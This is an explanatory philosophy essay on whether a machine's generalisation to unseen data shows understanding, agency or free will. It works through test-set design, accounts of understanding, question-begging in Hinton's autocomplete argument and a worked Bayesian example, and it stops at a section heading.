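# Does generalising to new data show that a machine understands, acts or has free will?

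## What does the argument from generalisation claim?

The argument from generalisation draws a conclusion about a learning machine's mind from the fact that the machine often gives correct answers to inputs that were not in its training data. The usual conclusion is that the machine understands what it is dealing with. Some people also conclude that it acts on goals of its own, and a few that it has free will. Others accept that such machines generalise but draw none of these conclusions.

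Generalisation here means correct performance on inputs that were not among a system's training examples. Memorisation is success that depends on having stored those examples. Definitions in the research literature often include more than performance. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of generalisation as the transfer of "knowledge or skills" from particular instances to new contexts. That wording is harmless in engineering, but an argument meant to show that a machine has a mind should not assume that the machine has knowledge, so the definition used here refers only to performance.

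### Training data and test data

A learning system gets better at a task by adjusting to examples, without a programmer writing out every rule. Most present systems are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the computer scientist Stratos Idreos describes a network that learns to find tumours. Its developers collect hundreds of medical images known to contain tumours and hundreds known not to. The weights start out random, so the first results are worthless. The developers compare the results with the known answers, alter the weights, add data where needed, and repeat until the results are correct. The images they use are called the training data.

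A high score on the training images proves little, because a system could reach it by storing every image with its label. Developers also try the system on test data, which are examples it did not see during training. Suppose they train it on 800 labelled images and test it on 200 others, half of which show tumours. A system that had only stored the 800 would have to guess and would get about 100 right. If it gets 190 right, it has picked up something in the images that goes with tumours. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes training as fitting a function *f* to pairs of inputs and desired outputs, (*x*, *y*), in the hope that *f*(*x*) will also be correct for an *x* outside those pairs.

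Success on the 200 held-back images doesn't show what the system has picked up. It might be the look of diseased tissue, or a faint mark left by the scanner in the ward where the sickest patients go, which would also appear in the held-back images.

The present debate centres on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that developers first train such a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Given "To be or not to", a well-trained model makes "be" the most probable continuation. Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it can hold a conversation. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of over 400 papers on language systems,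 Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) point out that it is hard to tell whether a test question is new, because there is so much training text and developers often keep it private.

### Three grades of newness

Test inputs can differ from the training examples in several ways, and a correct answer is worth more in some cases than in others.

**Held-back items from the same source.** The developers shuffle one collection and split it at random into training and test data, as with the 200 tumour images. This was the usual test of a language system for decades, according to Hupkes and colleagues. Because the split is random, the same *p*(*x*, *y*), the probability of meeting input *x* with correct answer *y*, governs both sets, which lets mathematicians prove results about the test. One framework, "probably approximately correct" learning, gives conditions under which a system fitted to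 a random sample is likely to have a low error rate on further draws from the same *p*. The test's weakness is that any accidental feature of the source, such as the scanner mark, appears in both the training and the test data. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year, but during the same period researchers kept finding ordinary variations on which high-scoring systems failed.

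Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data, so *p* has changed. For example, the tumour system might get images from another hospital with a different scanner, or a translation program trained on edited prose might get posts from an internet forum. A tumour system that relied on the mark now does badly, while one that learned the look of the tissue has a fair chance of doing well. Ilievski and colleagues point out that theory offers no general guarantee once *p* changes, so success has to be tested. Researchers also disagree about how far outside their training current systems get.

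**New combinations of familiar parts.** Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul", an example from Millière and Buckner, can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", which uses the same words and grammar. To test a machine for this ability, a researcher trains it on each part but withholds certain combinations, then tests it on those. Storing whole sentences doesn't help, and counting words helps little, because the counts are the same for both sentences even though they describe different situations. This kind of newness can occur with or without a change of source, so it doesn't rank neatly above the other two kinds on a single scale. It is the closest of the three to what people mean when they say that someone has grasped something and not just memorised it.

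Some researchers already build an assumption about understanding into such tests. Hupkes and colleagues describe studies whose designers assume that a correct understanding of language includes a grasp of how sentences are put together, and who therefore expect a system with that understanding to cope with new combinations. These designers assume that understanding leads to generalisation, but the argument from generalisation needs the converse, that a system which generalises also understands.

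### The argument in seven steps

Understanding here means grasping how the things in a subject are connected. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, takes this commonsense definition from philosophers whose fuller accounts differ. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of one's own goals. Free will is the control over one's choices that many philosophers think responsibility requires, though they disagree about whether anyone could have it if earlier events determine everything that happens.

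The whole chain then runs as follows.

1. The system handles new inputs as people do.
2. Whatever handles new inputs as people do understands.
3. So the system understands.
4. Whatever understands is an agent.
5. So the system is an agent.
6. Whatever is such an agent has free will.
7. So the system has free will.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 must also accept the other three. Step 1 is a claim about performance, which tests can assess directly, although "as people do" is ambiguous. It may mean that the system reaches the same answers as people or that it learns the way they do. Ilievski and colleagues stress that people generalise from a few examples, whereas statistical systems rely on very large numbers of them.

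Steps 2, 4 and 6 are linking premises. Step 2 links an observed performance to a mental capacity, and steps 4 and 6 each link one capacity to the next. More test results of the same kind cannot settle a linking premise. If a system answers a million new questions correctly, that strongly supports step 1 but adds no support for step 2, which is about what correct answers show about mental capacity.

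Few people defend all seven steps, but philosophers have defended large parts of similar arguments. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. Answering questions is also an action, anything that performs actions has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", but not that it has free will. Because they start with a claim about understanding, they begin roughly at step 3 and don't need step 2. They also treat the links as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn, which is more modest than the "whatever" in the list above.

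The argument from generalisation is part of Frank Martela's case for free will in AI. Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, examined two AI agents built on language models and concluded that such systems meet three conditions for free will: goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over their actions. He draws partly on the philosopher Christian List, who set out similar conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* summarises the study.

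A person can accept one step of the argument and reject the next. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, rejects step 2. She told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not, and on that view no range of correct answers would be enough. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants current models "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but warns against inferring agency from broad performance, which amounts to stopping at step 4. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List treats agency as only one of three requirements for free will. The other two are that the agent sometimes has more than one course of action open to it, and that its own beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. On List's account, then, an agent could lack free will, and step 6 needs more support than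 step 5 gives it.

Rejecting an inference does not show that its conclusion is false. List mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that current AI is a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. If Floridi is right, a version of step 5 could be true of a system that understands nothing, but it would need a different argument.

### Why the matter is in dispute now

Until recently, hardly anyone needed to decide about step 2, because no machine came near to satisfying step 1 outside narrow tasks. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, lists some of the results that changed this: AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, a large share of them very accurately, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, though this discovery is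 still disputed. An open problem has no published answer to memorise, but a proof of it may still be a new combination of familiar steps. Beisbart adds that even computer scientists struggle to explain why some models do so well on new data.

Researchers put great weight on generalisation but disagree about whether language models generalise or could understand. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. About 86% chose generalisation as relevant to intelligence, more than chose any other criterion. However, 54% judged it lacking in the language models of the day, and 29% would call those systems intelligent. These figures are only a rough guide to opinion on understanding, because the respondents were volunteers and the question was about intelligence.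 They also concern systems that are now about two years old. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Freeborn traces much of the disagreement to two reactions that the same systems provoke. When a system succeeds, people ask how it could do so without understanding, and when it fails, they ask how it could get that wrong if it understood anything. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model that could prompt both reactions. Trained on street directions in Manhattan, it gave accurate routes between points 99% of the time. But when they tried to reconstruct the map implied by its answers, they found nonexistent roads and leaps across Central Park.

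The first reaction assumes that nothing performs this well without understanding, which is close to step 2. The second assumes that nothing with understanding fails this badly. Together, they imply that the Manhattan model both understands the city and does not, so at least one assumption must be false, unless understanding comes in degrees or can be present in some areas and absent in others. Freeborn takes this last view, holding that present systems often have a real but "fractured" understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise objects to treating thought as something a machine either has at a human level or lacks entirely.

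Cappelen and Dever argue that a machine's failures don't show that it has no mind. Children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. The comparison shows that something with a mind can give bad answers, but it is less helpful in deciding whether a machine has a mind. People have many reasons besides good answers to think that a child has a mind, while the argument for the machine rests mostly on its good answers.

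## What would it be for a machine to understand?

How much a correct answer to a new question counts towards understanding depends on what understanding is. One claim, the constitutive one, is that understanding is the ability to handle new cases, just as being able to swim is being able to keep afloat and move through water. The evidential claim is that handling new cases is different from understanding but makes it more probable, as a fever makes an infection more probable. Anyone who makes the evidential claim has to ask what else could have produced the answers, just as a doctor asks what else could have caused the fever.

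AI researchers usually measure understanding by a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. Chen and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether these researchers take the score to be the understanding itself or only a sign of it, and they give an example in which the difference matters.

### Two ways to predict a fall

Imagine two programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a device that answers by finding the input in a stored list and returning the stored reply. Its list holds measured distances for a limited number of times. EQUATION stores no measurements and calculates the distance *d* from a formula:

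*d* = ½ × *g* × *t*²

Here *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so the formula gives 19.6 metres for a two-second fall. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls in LOOK-UP's list.

Two imaginary scientists accept these facts but disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance is at least part of understanding, and so chooses LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and chooses EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which the table captures only implicitly, if at all. Repeating the test would not settle their disagreement.

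Suppose the table has entries for one, two and three seconds, and both programs are given two and a half. LOOK-UP has nothing to return, but EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, which is about right for a steel ball. Dr Benchmark can now switch to EQUATION and still hold that understanding is a matter of performance, as long as what counts is performance on new inputs.

The missing time is a weaker test than it looks, however. If we ignore air resistance and add one instruction to LOOK-UP, to take the midpoint of the two neighbouring entries, it answers 31.9 metres. That is only 4% too high, although the program still contains no formula. But if the list stops at three seconds and the program extends a straight line through its last two entries, it gives 118 metres for a six-second fall, where the formula gives 176. We therefore learn more about how a program works from an input well outside the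 stored range than from one that falls in a gap.

EQUATION has limits too. For a skydiver who has fallen for 20 seconds, it gives 1,960 metres, more than twice the real distance. It generalises to new times, but not to conditions where air resistance matters.

### Abilities and internal models

Dr Benchmark's view is one of what Chen and colleagues call ability-based accounts, which hold that understanding consists in what a system does or can do, whatever goes on inside it. A rule that attributes a mental capacity on this basis is a behavioural criterion. One source of these accounts is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use, which others extended to the claim that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Philosophers disagree about which abilities matter. James Woodward emphasises the ability to answer "what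 if things had been different?" questions, such as how far the ball would fall in twice the time.

On an ability-based account, understanding could consist at least partly in the ability to generalise, but not in a test score. A test has a limited number of questions, while an ability covers indefinitely many, so even for Dr Benchmark the score is only evidence of the ability. It can also be hard to say how far the ability extends. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. A score can also mislead if developers have tuned the system to that benchmark.

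Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding depends on what a system has inside it. Many such accounts require an internal model, a structure that mirrors relations in the subject matter and that the system uses to produce its answers. EQUATION contains something like this and LOOK-UP does not, even if their answers on a test are identical. On such accounts, generalisation can only be evidence of understanding, and the evidence is weaker if something other than an internal model could have produced the same answers, as the patched table did at two and a half seconds.

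Defenders of model-based accounts have not agreed on which internal properties count towards understanding, and the methods for detecting those properties work only under limited conditions. An internal structure that mirrors the subject matter may also have no effect on what the system does. Suppose brain research showed that a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the student keeps misapplying the law. Most people would hesitate to say that the student understands it. This is one reason to prefer a hybrid account, which requires both a suitable internal model and the ability to use it.

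### History and experience

Some philosophers add a requirement about where a model or ability came from. An image classifier may sort certain pictures into a class labelled only "949". On this view, the number refers to strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Others reply that to understand language, a system must also have senses and a body, or intend to communicate something.

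Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a system could perform well without meeting such a requirement. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex through many conversations. It has never talked to another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. It would presumably respond to Alex B. as well as it does to Alex. Anyone who still says that it understands only Alex is relying on its history, and its success with new patients is irrelevant to that judgement.

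In the falling-object example, requiring a suitable history for understanding partly favours LOOK-UP, because its entries may come directly from measurements of real falls. But those measurements link it only to particular falls, so it would be generous to say that it understands gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, but EQUATION's accuracy suggests that real measurements shaped it somehow. Generalisation can therefore be indirect evidence of a suitable history, though it cannot replace one.

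Another possible requirement is felt experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that there is something the girl has not yet felt. If understanding love or grief requires such feelings, correct answers about new cases are not enough. The requirement is less plausible for falling objects, and it gives no clear way to choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may matter only as a cause. On this view, perhaps nobody can build an internal model of love without having loved, but the understanding consists in the model. The requirement about experience would then be a special case of the one about history.

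### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn has worked out one hybrid account in detail. It concerns "systematic understanding", which he defines without reference to consciousness or human psychology so that a machine could in principle have it. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
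2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable connections, which he calls bridge principles, link elements of the model to elements of the target.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so a model can be simplified and still be adequate. EQUATION's formula is adequate for a steel ball dropped from a balcony but not for the skydiver. The formula's bridge principles are the conventions that the input stands for seconds and the output for metres.

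The second condition needs a way to tell a pattern from a list. Freeborn takes his from information theory, in which the length of a description is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it in the most efficient code. Let *D* be the data and *H* a hypothesis about them. Then *H* captures a pattern only if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) < *L*(*D*)

*L*(*D*) is the length of the data written out in full, *L*(*H*) is the length of the hypothesis, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the length of what remains to be written once the hypothesis is given. Stating the hypothesis and then listing the corrections must take less space than writing out all the data.

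Suppose there are 1,000 measured distances that take 20 bits each, so *L*(*D*) is 20,000. The formula for falling objects might take 200 bits. Because it doesn't fit the measurements exactly, it might also need 6 bits of correction per measurement, which brings the total to 6,200 bits. LOOK-UP's hypothesis is the list itself, which needs no corrections, but *L*(*H*) is already 20,000, so there is no saving. With another 1,000 measurements, the formula still takes 200 bits and only the corrections increase, while the list grows to 40,000 bits. Freeborn characterises memorisation by this kind of growth, in which the length of the model increases with the amount of data and not with the complexity of the subject.

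He regards compression of this kind as necessary for understanding because a system that achieves none has only stored its examples. It isn't sufficient, because the pattern may hold in the sample but not in the target. Suppose half of the tumour system's 800 training images show tumours. Listing the labels takes 800 bits, one per image. The rule "tumour if the scanner mark is present" might take 50 bits, and if it mislabels 80 images, identifying those exceptions takes about 370 more. The total of 420 is well under 800, so the rule achieves the required compression, although it contains nothing about tumours. It is a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the right answer in training but does not reflect how the subject matter works.

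Freeborn therefore also requires the pattern to be stable. He proposes changing features of the situation that should make no difference to the property and checking that the prediction stays roughly the same. In symbols, *p̂*(*S*, *ω*) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, *π*(*ω*)), where *p̂* is the prediction that system *S* makes, *ω* is a situation and *π* is one of the irrelevant changes. For the tumour system, *π* might alter the brightness or erase the scanner mark, and erasing the mark makes the shortcut fail.

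Someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on the purpose. A tester who didn't suspect the scanner mark might never think of erasing it. Even a system that passes has met only a necessary condition for not memorising. Freeborn requires success on new inputs, but his first condition also requires a model inside the system, and test answers are only indirect evidence of that.

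### Is there one thing to define?

Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, considers arguments about whether machines "really" understand to be arguments about definitions, whereas all the accounts so far try to say what understanding requires. He thinks the ordinary word covers a cluster of capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines have different subsets of them. In his view, the word is too imprecise to settle which subset is necessary for real understanding.

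Sloman lists about a dozen typical features of using symbols with understanding. They include linking symbols to things, building complex symbols out of simple ones, drawing inferences, detecting errors in stored information, extending the language to meet new needs, and using symbols to form goals. Even a simple computer has some of these. A memory address in an instruction makes the computer act on that location, and he counts this causal link as a primitive kind of reference. A filing cabinet also holds information but has no such link. What people understand also matters to them, a feature on his list that he found missing from existing computers.

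Sloman declines to define understanding, but he doesn't think that behaviour settles everything. He imagines a programmer with extraordinary foresight who prepares a huge lookup table with answers to all our questions. The table might pass every test and still fail later, since nobody can rely on it to deal with situations the programmer didn't anticipate. No finite set of tests rules this out, so Sloman recommends looking at a machine's design to find out why it has succeeded so far. He wants to know whether the good behaviour will continue, whereas Dr Decode looks inside because that is where understanding is.

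Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, also rejects the search for a single correct definition. Following Wittgenstein, he starts from the idea that to say someone understands is to say that they can do something in the right way, which varies with the setting. People use different standards when they say that a school pupil, an engineer and a mathematics professor understand calculus, and none of these is the one real standard. He calls understanding a "travelling concept" because it changes to suit each practice but remains recognisable. Understanding also comes in degrees, and people often measure it against a comparison class, as when they say that a child understands something well for a four-year-old. So "Do these systems understand?" has no simple yes or no answer until someone supplies a standard.

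On this view, wide generalisation is relevant because it shows an ability, but we rarely say that a person understands on the basis of one ability alone. Stokhof's watch reminds him every hour to stand up, even when he is ill. It responds to the time but cannot take account of the larger situation. He also points out that verbal tests work for people because people who can give the right words usually have other abilities too. We wouldn't say that someone knows where Amsterdam is if they could answer "in the Netherlands" but couldn't find either place on a map.

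The bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, raises the same problem. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the top 10%. Such a score is good evidence that a human candidate understands the law, because people who score that well usually have relevant knowledge, experience and an ability to handle new cases. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not be true of a machine, so the same score may be weaker evidence.

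Stokhof argues that chatbots cannot understand language as people do, because human understanding joins words to bodily action and chatbots have no bodies. He says that calling what they do "understanding" is "forking the concept". He sees no reason in principle why later systems could not combine speech with physical action, but he doubts that this would settle whether they understand, because people would still have to decide whether to accept them as participants in their practices.

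Stokhof denies that we can use a concept however we like, since our bodies, our surroundings and the purposes of our practices all limit which uses make sense. Decisions about words also leave much about a machine unchanged. For example, LOOK-UP will have no answer for a time that is missing from its list, even if people decide to say that it understands.

### Do thin definitions make it too easy?

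A critic may object that almost anything can understand if the definition is undemanding enough. EQUATION is a single line of arithmetic, yet it seems to meet all four of Freeborn's conditions. The critic might add that the word "understand" is no longer useful if a pocket calculator can understand gravity.

Freeborn guards against one version of this worry by requiring that the bridge principles be fixed before the system goes into use, operate automatically, and be part of the system's own competence. If a physicist types ½ × 9.8 × 2² into a calculator and reads the result as metres, the physicist makes the connection with falling objects, so the calculator fails. A device with a built-in timer and a display in metres would pass, but it would understand only how distance depends on time when air resistance is negligible. Saying that it "understands gravity" sounds absurd mainly because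 the phrase suggests far more than that.

Freeborn's four conditions do not require a system to have found its model for itself. He trained two versions of a neural network on observations of Mars by the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe. One version fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky. For the other, he built in Johannes Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses around the Sun. This second version estimated the length of the Martian year at 687.05 days, against a modern figure of about 687, and the orbit's eccentricity (its departure from a circle) at 0.096, against 0.093. By his conditions, it understands more than the first version does. But much of the credit belongs to Kepler, and Freeborn accepts that it is debatable how far the network itself understands. A critic who thinks a system must discover the pattern for itself wants a further condition about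 how the system got its model, which Freeborn has left out.

His definition still excludes LOOK-UP and the tumour system that relied on the scanner mark, despite that system's high score. The objection has more force against a purely ability-based definition, on which understanding is just answering new questions correctly. The second step of the argument from generalisation, that a system understands if it handles new inputs as people do, would then be true by definition. But the conclusion that the system understands would only repeat that it handles new inputs. The later step from understanding to agency would also become much harder to defend, because EQUATION answers new questions correctly but pursues no goals.

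Freeborn does not offer his account as an analysis of the everyday word "understanding", or as sufficient for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. With those limits stated, a thin definition is harmless. It causes trouble when someone shows that a system understands in the thin sense and then relies on it to understand in a richer one. For instance, they might trust it to notice that circumstances have changed, which Stokhof's watch could not do.

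A demanding definition can make it just as easy to conclude that machines don't understand. If understanding requires felt experience, someone sure that machines feel nothing can deny that they understand without looking at any test results. Such a requirement needs a reason other than that machines fail it. There is a fair case for requiring felt experience to understand grief, but hardly any for requiring it to understand how far a steel ball falls in two and a half seconds.

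## How do the premises carry the conclusion?

Someone who says that a system understands because it handles new inputs may be making any of four arguments, which use nearly the same words but need different support.

### Four arguments that sound alike

The simplest argument is deductive. Its first premise is that anything understands if it handles new inputs as people do, and its second is that this system handles new inputs as people do. The conclusion is that the system understands. If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The first premise is the riskier one, because a single system that handled new inputs as people do but understood nothing would refute it.

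If we reverse the linking premise, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if the system understood, it would generalise; it does generalise; so it understands. A program that understood tumours would do well on held-back images, but so would one that relied on the scanner mark, so the premises can be true when the conclusion is false. The fallacy is tempting because "if it understood, it would generalise" is much easier to believe than "if it generalises, it understands".

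Inference to the best explanation starts from the same two premises but draws a weaker conclusion. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a missing laptop and footprints by the window. A friend may have borrowed the laptop and left through the window, but a burglary might also explain a broken lock, so it is reasonable to conclude that there was a burglary until the friend apologises for taking the laptop. Floridi and colleagues warn that this reasoning is a fallacy if anyone mistakes it for deduction. It depends on comparing rival explanations, which is easy to forget when a machine gives an impressive answer.

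A probabilistic argument puts numbers on that comparison. It uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

*P*(*h*|*e*) ∝ *P*(*e*|*h*) × *P*(*h*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. *P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. *P*(*e*|*h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a number proportional to *P*(*h*|*e*), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Some philosophers regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of this calculation, while others think it is a different kind of reasoning.

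The deduction suits anyone who holds the constitutive claim, while the evidential claim fits the last two arguments better.

### Valid arguments that prove nothing

A valid deduction can fail to give its listener a reason to accept the conclusion. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, imagines that Kyle doubts whether the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand and asks Paris to prove it. She replies that it is in New Zealand, and that it is therefore in New Zealand. Her argument is valid, because its premise can't be true without its conclusion being true. But it lacks what Walton calls a probative function, because it offers Kyle no evidence for the conclusion he doubts.

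An argument begs the question when its premise repeats its conclusion. Different wording often hides the repetition, as when someone argues that free speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest for everyone to express their opinions without limit. If understanding is defined purely as an ability, the argument from generalisation has the same fault, because saying that the machine generalises then amounts to saying that it understands.

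Walton compares two models of begging the question. In the epistemic model, a proof should move from what is better known to what is less well known, so an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on already having reason to believe the conclusion. In the dialectical model, one person has to prove something that another doubts, and the argument begs the question if the doubter could accept a premise only by relying on the conclusion. Walton thinks the two models can work together, and that the test in both is whether the argument fulfils its probative function.

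Both models raise a problem for the linking premise. Suppose someone believes it because everyone they have met who handled new questions well also understood them. All those cases are people, so it is an open question whether the pattern extends to machines. If this person counts a language model as a confirming case, they have already decided that it understands, so they can't use the premise to prove it.

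### Hinton on autocomplete

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, gave a well-known version of the argument in an interview with The New Yorker. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports his reply to people who call chatbots "glorified autocomplete". Hinton said that anyone who wants to be really good at predicting the next word has to understand what is being said. "That's the only way," he added, and so training a system to predict very well forces it to understand. In steps, the argument is:

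1. Only a system that understands what is being said can predict the next word really well.
2. Large language models predict the next word really well.
3. So large language models understand what is being said.

The argument is valid only if "really good" means the same thing in both premises. If it means predicting nearly as well as anyone possibly could, across all the subjects people write about, the first premise is plausible, but it is harder to show that any existing model is that good. If it means predicting as well as the chatbots of 2023 did, the second premise is true, but the first needs a defence.

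The meaning of "understand" can shift too. *Can AGI Think?* quotes another version, in which Hinton first says that predicting the next word requires understanding what the question was, and then that models which predict the next word "understand the world". Understanding a question is different from understanding the world. Rothman reports that Hinton typed "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. ChatGPT replied that the line implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could work out both readings of a new pun, but much weaker evidence that it understood addiction.

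Sommers charges that Hinton's argument begs the question. A reader made much the same complaint in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). The reader asks how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to be very good at autocomplete, since the whole argument relies on that premise. The reader then argues that ChatGPT is very good at autocomplete but doesn't understand, so understanding is not the only way. That argument is valid too. Each side relies on a premise that the other rejects, so neither has given the other a reason to change its mind.

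On the dialectical model, the charge is fair to what Hinton said in the interview, because the only reason he gives a doubter to believe the first premise is that there is no other way. On the epistemic model, whether the charge is fair depends on why Hinton believes the premise. If he believes it because ChatGPT explained his joke and so must have understood it, he is relying on the conclusion. If he believes it from studying what prediction requires, he isn't, and he could answer the charge by giving that reason.

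### What could support the linking premise?

One reason comes from Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter, who has worked on language systems. In a comment on the same post, he argues that a program can't hold a sensible conversation unless it represents what is going on in it. It has to work out who did what to whom, and in what order, or it will get its pronouns wrong. Suppose a story says that Jerry lent Paul a bicycle and it came back with a flat tyre, then continues "Jerry was annoyed with". The next word is probably "Paul". A program might get one such story right by luck, but to get thousands of new ones right, with the names and events rearranged, it would need some way of keeping track of who had the bicycle. Carpenter says people usually call this a model of the world.

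This argument doesn't assume that chatbots understand, so it doesn't beg the question. It supports a narrower premise, that success at this kind of task requires some record of the people and events in a story. Someone with a model-based account of understanding may accept such a record as the start of an internal model, but someone who requires felt experience will not. The argument also assumes that no simpler method would succeed at the task, and designers of language tests have often overlooked such methods.

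Gelman's own objection is that people can respond well with little thought. In research meetings, he often listens to a problem and says what it reminds him of. He finds this "shallow, associative response" useful, but it feels different from having to stop and reason carefully. He concludes that Hinton has failed to distinguish these two kinds of human thinking, and may be crediting chatbots with careful reasoning when they are only responding by association.

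As Carpenter points out, the example is weaker than it looks, because Gelman's quick remarks may draw on what he learned by slower reasoning. The remarks show that an expert can answer well without working everything out again, but not that someone who had never understood statistics could do the same. Another reader, a teacher, offers a better case. Some students wrote essays with perfect formatting and plenty of references but took their ideas almost entirely from the sample papers. They got good grades with little understanding of their own, though they would probably have done worse on a topic with no sample paper to copy.

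Another way to support the premise is to rule out rival explanations one at a time, using tests that a machine would probably fail if the rival explanation were correct. This supports only the weaker claim that understanding is the most probable explanation of the machine's success, rather than the only possible one.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that exactly one of three things explains a system's answers: it understands the subject, it has memorised its examples, or it uses a shortcut. We start by giving these explanations probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The system then passes two tests. The first uses held-back items from the same source as the training data. The second uses items on which the shortcut usually gives the wrong answer.

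| Explanation | Prior | Chance of passing first test | Probability after first test | Chance of passing second test | Probability after second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Memorisation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

To get the probabilities after the first test, we multiply each explanation's prior by the chance of passing if that explanation is true. This gives 0.18 for understanding, 0.05 for memorisation and 0.24 for a shortcut, which add up to 0.47. Dividing each by 0.47 gives 0.38, 0.11 and 0.51. We then repeat the calculation for the second test, using these results as the new priors.

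Passing the first test nearly doubles the probability that the system understands, but a shortcut is now the most probable explanation. A system that understands has a 0.9 chance of passing and one with a shortcut has a 0.8 chance, so a pass does little to separate them. It mainly makes memorisation less likely. A thousand more questions of the same kind might show that the score wasn't luck, but they wouldn't make a shortcut much less likely. On the second test, a system that understands is eight times as likely to pass as one with a shortcut, so a single pass raises the probability of understanding from 0.38 to 0.85.

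The result depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who starts with 0.02 for understanding, and divides the rest between memorisation and a shortcut in the same proportions as before, ends at about 0.32. That is sixteen times their starting figure, but they still think the system probably doesn't understand. The calculation also assumes that these three explanations are the only ones. If a second shortcut that nobody has thought of would also pass both tests, 0.85 is too high.

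Such tests can't settle some disagreements. Suppose someone thinks that a system must be conscious to understand, and splits the 0.2 into two hypotheses: the system has a good internal model of the subject and feels something (0.02), or it has the same model but feels nothing (0.18). If feeling makes no difference to the answers, the chances of passing are the same under both hypotheses, 0.9 for the first test and then 0.8 for the second. After the system passes both tests, the probabilities are about 0.085 and 0.77, still in the ratio of one to nine. However many tests the system passes, this person's probability that it understands can never rise above 0.1. If they start out certain that machines feel nothing, it stays at zero.

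*Exchange with ChatGPT on the “Easy” and “Hard” Problem of Cognitive Science*, on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog, contains a general version of this point. In it, ChatGPT restates Harnad's view that two accounts of how a mind works could match every observable ability and still differ on whether anything feels. Only the one who feels can observe the feeling, so performance can't show which account is right. Someone can still reasonably require consciousness, but they should then say that the test results are irrelevant, and not treat a failed test as evidence for their view.

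### "It only predicts words"

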